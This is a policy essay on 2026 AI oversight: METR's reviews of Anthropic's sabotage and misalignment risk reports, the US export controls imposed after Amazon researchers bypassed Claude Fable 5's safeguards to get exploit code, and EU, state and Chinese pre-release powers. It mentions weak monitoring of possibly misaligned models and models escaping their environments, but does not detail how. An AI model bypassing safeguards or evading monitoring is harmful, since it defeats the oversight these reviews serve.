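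The withheld examples made Jurkovic and colleagues think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But people who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to find this out.

Jurkovic and colleagues also couldn't confidently rule out that the models were misaligned, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for ruling this out. They weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much a favourable review should reassure anyone. Suppose a review like this one would conclude that the risk is low 90% of the time when it is low, and 60% of the time when it isn't. Someone who was 50% confident that the risk was low should then be only 60%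 confident after a favourable review.

The reviewers had less to work with than METR had a year earlier. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had provided redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff. METR acknowledged that even those practices wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic has since given reviewers more access again, but access has fallen and risen through negotiation, with no obvious connection to how dangerous the models were.

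### Secret evidence and findings that nobody could enforce

In November METR published an assessment based on much better access, this time of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing.

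Redaction is a bigger problem for METR than it would be for a regulator, which could act on evidence it kept secret. METR can only try to persuade people, which requires evidence it can show them.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic set that threshold, revised it after its previous report, and itself decides whether a model has reached it. If METR and Anthropic disagreed, no official was responsible for deciding which was right.

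An earlier disagreement was sharper. In February Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. The criticism had no legal effect, though it might have had one under an approval regime.

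Anthropic sometimes responds to reviewers. While METR was reviewing Anthropic's February report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, the company supplied a revised document, and METR (2026) expected the public version to reflect it. That counts in favour of voluntary review, although a better report doesn't necessarily mean a safer model.

Since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish of their risk analysis, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026) in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

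Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects that comparison. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, since some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI developers and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. METR's published criticisms count somewhat against the idea that it is too friendly to do the job. But Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banks clearly fails on this point, because a bank can't end its supervisors' access when it dislikes their findings.

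Most of the detailed evidence in this section comes from Anthropic because it has let outsiders write about it at length. Its record may therefore look worse than that of companies that publish less. A law that relied on voluntary disclosure would give those companies little reason to change.

### Would compulsion spoil the cooperation?

British politicians have argued about this for most of 2026. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but its government hasn't done so. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a regulator with compulsory access and power over release conditions, which would do much to fulfil that promise.

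In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oliver Ritchie, a Labour supporter, similarly proposes making the Seoul promises enforceable. His main example is an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic chose which businesses could use it early to prepare their defences. UK AISI examined the model, but the British government had no formal say in who got access.

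Ministers kept the option of regulation open for a while. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters in the summer that the government would consider regulation if voluntary safeguards fell short. Narayan (2026) also wrote to Liam Byrne, the Commons committee's chair, that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was much less open to legislation. He told the BBC that if Britain had legislated, it might have "lost access to the frontier models", and that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also fear that UK AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release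 to become normal, and Byrne replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

The officials' fear is worth taking seriously, because a company has less reason to be frank with a tester who might use its answers to stop a launch. Suppose testers find a fraction *d* of a model's serious faults, and companies voluntarily fix a fraction *f* of those. Voluntary testing then removes *d* × *f* of the faults. Now suppose that a power to stop launches makes companies fix everything testers find, but also makes them less open, so that testers find a smaller fraction, *d*′. The power removes more faults than voluntary testing only if *d*′ is greater than *d* × *f*. For example, if companies already fix 90% of the faults testers find, the power would do worse if it reduced the number found by more than a tenth.

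This is a good argument against using heavy legal powers in every routine test. But it depends on giving every fault equal weight, and the faults that a company refuses to fix are probably the ones that would force it to cancel a launch. One of these could matter more than all the others together. The argument also depends on compulsion reducing what testers find, but a right to read logs might help them find more.

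The history of other industries supports both sides. A regulator's power can encourage concealment. Boeing's staff, for example, planned to play down MCAS partly because the FAA could demand more training. But American nuclear operators have kept opening their plants to INPO, their industry's own inspectors, even though the public regulator can read INPO's reports and close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom.

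Ritchie would keep UK AISI separate from the new regulator and strictly limit what they could share, so that developers would be frank with testers. He points out that UK AISI already keeps companies' secrets from the competition and communications regulators. This might reassure developers, but limits strict enough to reassure all of them could prevent UK AISI from telling the only body that could stop a dangerous model about it. That would recreate the gap between testing and enforcement that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants to close. Parliament could require UK AISI to report a short list of serious dangers and let it keep everything else confidential. Companies might then steer testers away from evidence of those dangers, so testers would still need a right to see more than companies offered.

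He also doubts that today's cooperation will last. Companies currently get a useful free service from UK AISI. As models become more dangerous, the institute will have more bad news to deliver, and a company that ignores a warning could face a negligence claim. A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer that it never receive one. A reserve power to demand access would stop companies from avoiding warnings by refusing tests, and the government might rarely need to use it. This is a prediction, since no developer has yet withdrawn from UK AISI's tests for this reason, but it follows from incentives that already exist.

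Whether Reynolds is right to worry about losing the models altogether depends on what the law would require. A duty to allow a test that a company already allows would change very little for the company, so it's hard to believe that OpenAI or Google would leave the British market over it. A power to block releases or demand expensive changes is more likely to make companies launch late in Britain or not at all. These companies still sell in the EU, where the Commission has statutory powers over them, but the EU is a much bigger market to give up. The US government might also object, since CAISI's official duties include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

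Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports Reynolds's broader point that domestic legislation can't slow the most advanced AI. He is right about some dangers. If somebody abroad used an American model to make a virus, a British ban on the model wouldn't keep the virus out. Ritchie accepts this, but replies that Britain could still ban a model that is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, whatever the United States decided.

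Declining to legislate doesn't guarantee access to AI models either. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) recounts how American export controls temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models in 2026. British users lost access even though Britain had passed no AI law that could have prompted retaliation.

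## How the US executive acted on AI releases in 2026 without a new statute

When the US government imposed the export controls that cut off British users, it wanted a say over AI releases but had no law made for that purpose. The Trump administration had promised to free AI companies from regulation, but after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Mythos in April 2026, it looked for a way to examine such models before their public release. Over the next eight months it used a voluntary scheme, a 2018 export law, a private request and a non-binding accord.

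### The June executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Officials and developers would also choose "trusted partners", who would get each model early so they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

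Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) describes a May draft that asked for at least 90 days of early access. The signed order shortens that period by less than it appears to, because it counts back from release to the trusted partners, while the draft counted back from public release. If those partners had a model for a month before the public did, which the order doesn't require, officials would have up to 60 days with it before general release.

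The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside the scheme.

In the order, Trump cited his general authority as president but no particular statute. That authority lets him direct federal agencies, but a president normally needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies, so the scheme had to be voluntary. The order also states that it does not create compulsory licensing. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credits that provision to David Sacks, a White House adviser who thinks licensing would let the biggest developers capture their regulator.

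Under the disclaimer, the section on frontier models doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, but this isn't a promise never to license models. A separate clause preserves every power that agencies already had, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Why two models disappeared

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. A Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

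The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The administration says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the requirement applied "until further notice", as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports.

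The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

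Anthropic later tested this claim. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had in one case got Fable to write code that exploited a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence for its own view, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account is more convincing.

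### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. New controls usually go through public rule-making, but the department can skip this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

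The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, but restricted people from every country. A chatbot's user also receives only the model's answers, not the model itself. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

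The government's best reply is that a competitor can train a copy on a model's answers, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He argues that the weights are clearly technology and that instructions for a cyberattack might be too, because the rules cover information needed to develop certain hacking tools. That would justify blocking some of Fable's answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a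 bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered remote access.

Lutnick also invoked a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which the department had never used, according to an export-control expert quoted by Reuters. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that the statute sets out for this power. They also asked what evidence he had, whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and what would persuade him to lift the order.

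No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The case might have been hard to win because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show something more, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

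Even if the order was legal, it was poorly matched to the danger. If Fable could help hackers, it could help American ones, whom the order didn't cover. The order also let Anthropic keep using both models internally, as long as the staff involved were Americans or permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that excluding other staff might remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### How the controls ended

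Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. The company trained a new filter that, it reports, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable the next day.

A narrow repair, finished in about two weeks, ended the worldwide shutdown. If an official could have ordered Anthropic to block only that behaviour in Fable, much as California banned Waymo's cars only from freeways, the result would probably have been about as safe and far less disruptive. An "is informed" letter could only require a licence, which gave Lutnick something to bargain with but didn't let him order the narrower block directly.

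One official gave Axios a different reason for the shutdown, saying the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its national security systems against the models. That is a sensible reason for a delay, but it would have been a much better reason to delay the launch, before any customers relied on the models. It would also have been easy to set an end date for that delay.

Anthropic afterwards promised to give government testers expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing power. This is weak evidence against the British officials' fear that legal powers would make developers less open, because Anthropic made these promises while it was trying to keep its products on sale, and a company can grant more access without becoming more candid. Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according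 to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

### A request to OpenAI and a secret framework

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6. The government asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this bad news. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is probably part of the reason, but OpenAI had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years and may also have thought a short delay was reasonable.

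Officials finished the voluntary framework by the early August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the administration decided not to publish the final version. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who said a covered model has closed weights, state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria.

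Some of its details are good. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, few employees can use them, and detailed logs record access. Thirty days is also about twice as long as METR had for Mythos 5.1.

Some secrecy is also reasonable, since published hacking tests would be easy to game and would show foreign governments what the NSA misses. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know who reviews a model or what happens when reviewers and the company disagree. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that even companies still didn't know how to begin the process or who would examine their models. One source said the government was more or less assuming that developers would recognize a frontier model when they made one.

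Only a handful of firms attended when officials presented the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and smaller and open-source developers worry that it will favour their larger rivals. The framework exempts models with published weights. This spares open-source developers a burden, but it is a strange choice for a security policy, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

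### The September accord and the SI Force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the accord contained safety promises but no dates. The White House's Super Intelligence task force, or SI Force, is responsible for following up on it. The task force is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and adopted its charter in October.

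On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed that each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

The accord is non-binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and has no penalties. It therefore needs no statute, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. After June, however, a company has reason to think officials might still be able to respond.

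Outside auditors are an improvement for any signatory that had none. But each company will hire its own, which is the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. Companies have less than four weeks to find an auditor, and few organisations can do the work, so they will probably turn to people they already know. The steps due by the deadlines concern how companies organise their safety work, and none of them gives an auditor or the task force the power to hold back a model.

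### How the measures compare

When an agency can stop a release, the company can reasonably expect some warning, a stated standard, evidence it can answer, action proportionate to the danger, an end date and an independent appeal.

| | June order and August framework | Export controls on Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | September accord and deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | President's authority over agencies | 2018 export law, stretched to cover remote use | None cited | None needed for a voluntary promise |
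| Notice | Private briefings for selected companies | A request, then a letter with immediate effect | Shortly before launch | Four weeks for the first deadline |
| Standard | Classified, and limited to hacking | General risk of military-intelligence use | None published | Control standards due in January |
| Evidence | Test results, shared when officials think it appropriate | Verbal at first; later a review of Amazon's report | None published | Reports from auditors the companies hire |
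| Proportion | Light | Severe: everyone lost both models | Moderate: a smaller launch | Light |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days | None set; lasted 18 days | None published; lasted 12 days | Dates, but no penalties |
| Appeal | Company can decline to take part | No clear route | Company could refuse, at some risk | Company can withdraw |

The gentler measures did reasonably well here, mainly because companies can refuse them. The export controls were the only measure that could stop an unwilling developer, and they did badly in nearly every respect.

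### Speed and its price

The best defence of the export controls is that they worked quickly. Anthropic released Fable on a Tuesday, and it was unavailable by Friday night. If the flaw had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, waiting for Congress to write a law would have been reckless. Christakis allows in *The Anthropic episode* that the concern may have been legitimate even if the response was misguided. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and harsh critic of the administration, accepts that another government might have done something similar.

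Speed doesn't excuse all the other faults, though. Lutnick could have acted just as fast and still set a two-week limit, or shown Anthropic the report. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of any standard process or proportionate remedy, which leaves officials with emergency controls and private pressure.

Critics also suspect a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

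Some evidence suggests that officials were not singling out Anthropic. Two weeks later, they also asked OpenAI to limit its launch, and Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic while its dispute with the Pentagon continued. The original complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little obvious reason to hurt it. The public record isn't enough to establish the officials' motive. This is a serious fault in the process, because without a published standard, even honest officials can't show that they treated two companies alike.

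The secret framework creates similar opportunities for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model and refuses the other party. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did, especially now that the government's own testers report informally to a White House office. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, warns that because every model has flaws, a government that can shut one down whenever somebody reports a flaw can shut down any of them.

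### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement de facto licensing, and the administration's language sometimes supports that description. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". For a few weeks in June and July, two of the leading developers could not launch or relaunch a model widely until officials were satisfied.

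A true approval regime would bind every covered developer and give those it approved some legal security. Under the 2026 arrangement, a company that never submits its model breaks no law, and models with published weights are exempt. Approval also offers little protection. If Reuters' source is right, the government had cleared Fable before the launch and shut it down three days later. "Ad hoc governance", a phrase used in Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, describes the arrangement more accurately.

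The result is closer to a voluntary notification system in which the government can also step in unpredictably to stop a model. Developers face much of the uncertainty of licensing, but the public doesn't get the main benefit of licensing, which is assurance that someone has examined every dangerous model before release. Anthropic itself said in its statement on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

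## What AI laws in force let regulators do before release

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the statutory process Anthropic asked for. Since 2 August 2026 it has let officials demand information from developers, examine their models and restrict them. The Act's text supports using these powers before release only in a few situations, though some press accounts say simply that they extend to unreleased models. American state laws require disclosure but don't let officials run a model. China tests chatbots before they open to the public, mostly for forbidden speech.

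### What the EU AI Act provides

The Act's strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models.

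Under Article 52, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can know this very early because, according to Recital 112, companies plan training and reserve computing power in advance. Suppose a company plans a 60-day training run that will use 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a steady rate. The model will pass the threshold on day 20, but the two weeks start when the company settles the plan, because it knows then that the model will pass. The Commission might therefore hear about the model before training begins. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply.

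Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. It can fine a company for a misleading answer. The article doesn't mention entering premises or questioning staff under oath, both of which American bank examiners can do.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Article 92 allows this when documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can trigger such an investigation. The panel has up to 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

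Article 92 mentions access through APIs and source code, which might have left other kinds of access in dispute for years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles much of this by letting evaluators ask for the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. They can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which would probably include the "helpful-only" versions that staff use. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep the tests secret.

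This is much better access than CAISI or UK AISI can demand. The regulation also requires the Commission to consider whether the outside experts have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A strict reading could rule out many of the few qualified testers.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also order the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. For these harsher measures, the article requires only that they be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises and make them binding, which would have suited the narrow repair that ended the American dispute over Fable.

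The Act calls all these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That may still be too low to deter some companies. If delaying a launch would cost a company $3 billion, as in the earlier example, a single maximum fine would exceed that loss only if the company's annual revenue were above $100 billion.

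Most of the relevant developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act, though Meta refused. Kwon and Casper note that the code requires a detailed safety report on each model when the developer places it on the market. This report is probably the most useful document the AI Office gets about a new model, but the developer doesn't need the office's approval to release it. For a model in internal use, the main document is a much more general safety framework that covers the company's whole approach.

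### Whether these powers reach an unreleased model

Nearly all of the European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act seem not to apply to a new model that its developer is still testing. The powers cover general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of these, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) excludes the same activities from the Act's scope, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the definition makes this doubtful.

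The duty to notify is an exception, since a developer can know months before finishing a model that it will pass the threshold. The Act therefore seems to cover at least some unreleased models, but lawmakers may have wanted the Commission to know about them without letting it intervene yet.

The Act covers internal use better than it covers testing. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can count as having placed a model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes, unless they pose systemic risk. A frontier model that only the developer's staff use could therefore legally count as being on the market.

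That argument has weaknesses. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself. The Act's definition of putting a system into service covers a company's own use "in the Union", so a developer that used a model only in California could argue that the rule doesn't apply. The Act also exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper call this exemption narrow, and it wouldn't cover a model that writes code for a company's products. But a company might claim it for a model that only runs AI experiments.

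The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer another way to act before release. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes them as saying that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" and includes the developer's later work on it. The Commission could therefore argue that an unreleased update to a model the developer already sells is part of a model on the market. This argument wouldn't work for a model from a new pretraining run, and large jumps in ability usually come from such models.

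The implementing regulation goes furthest. In urgent cases, it lets the Commission order interim measures before opening a formal case, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To block a launch this way, the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage. If a company has given proper notice of a dangerous new model and followed the rules so far, it's hard to see what the violation would be. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act contain no interim power of this kind, so a developer could ask the EU's courts to decide whether the Commission had gone beyond the Act.

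Under the text of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can learn that a frontier model is coming, and it has a good case for examining one that a company already uses inside the EU. It can probably also examine an update to a released model. It has no general right to test a new model before launch or to make the developer wait, so the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval for release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house, which is sensible advice while no court has ruled on the question.

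### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August, the AI Office depended on developers' cooperation, much as UK AISI does. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that providing information and model access would not become mandatory until then, according to Agence Europe. At that point, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, less than half the number of UK AISI's technical staff.

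The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for when dialogue isn't enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

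In September, after a series of break-ins by AI agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control.

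The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Virkkunen said the requests to developers covered their security, external evaluation of their models, and how they monitor the models' use. Security includes whether a model can break out of the environment it runs in.

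UK AISI can ask again when it gets an incomplete answer, but the AI Office has the statutory power to fine a company that still won't answer. The process is slow, though. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the office might open its first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). That would be about five months after the incidents. The Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation or a restriction on any model by then, so nobody knows whether its stronger powers work in practice.

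### American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessment by the time they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

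SB 53 covers some internal use of models. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use themselves, usually every three months. But Kwon and Casper point out that the state doesn't get the test results behind these summaries. The law also requires a company to review its risk assessment before using a model "extensively" internally, and doesn't define how much use counts as extensive.

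California can indirectly discourage a release. If a company's framework promises not to release a model with a certain ability until particular safeguards are in place, breaking that promise violates the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. However, the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons, and $1 million is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

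New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Besides the register and the 72-hour reporting deadline, it requires summaries of internal use and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Kwon and Casper found that it lacked SB 53's protections for whistleblowers, which is a disadvantage because staff may be the only people who know about an internal system. Illinois's SB 315 introduces comparable disclosure rules in 2027 and its compulsory independent audits in 2028. An audit might reveal that a company had ignored its own safety rules, but the summary may be published long after the release.

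None of the three laws lets state officials run a model or stop its release. According to Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, American state AI laws generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give no one the power to halt a system. Perez examined forty AI laws, guidelines and similar documents from the United States, Europe and Asia, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven.

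Countries without a frontier developer have even less control over model developers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that, of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU legally required model developers to carry out evaluations. Only 22% of the provisions they collected were in binding law. Several governments had created bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies could act on their findings.

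### China's tests before a service opens

China requires something much closer to approval. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Companies must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They generally can't launch the service until the regulator has accepted the filing.

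*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical standard from 2024, requires companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Companies also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of those they sample. A third set contains ordinary questions, of which the model may refuse no more than 5%, so that a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

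The regulator also tests models itself by asking them questions through accounts that companies supply. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials sometimes did this at a company's office and that the process could take months. By March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services.

The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. A model could do well on tests for all of them and still be able to plan a serious cyberattack. The pass mark also suits ordinary content better than catastrophic risks. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, but one correct answer about making a biological weapon might be enough to cause a disaster.

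China's system shows that a government can check hundreds of AI services before they open. Schwab and colleagues note that the most capable models still come mostly from the United States and China, so the checks evidently haven't destroyed the industry. But this is weak evidence of what a demanding safety review would cost, because the Chinese tests are fairly cheap to run. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover internal deployment at all.

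| Law | Information | Access | Testing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of the largest models; documents and answers on request | Can include weights, servers and everything employees can use | AI Office or its appointed experts | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines up to 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | None for officials | Developer tests its own models | Fines only |
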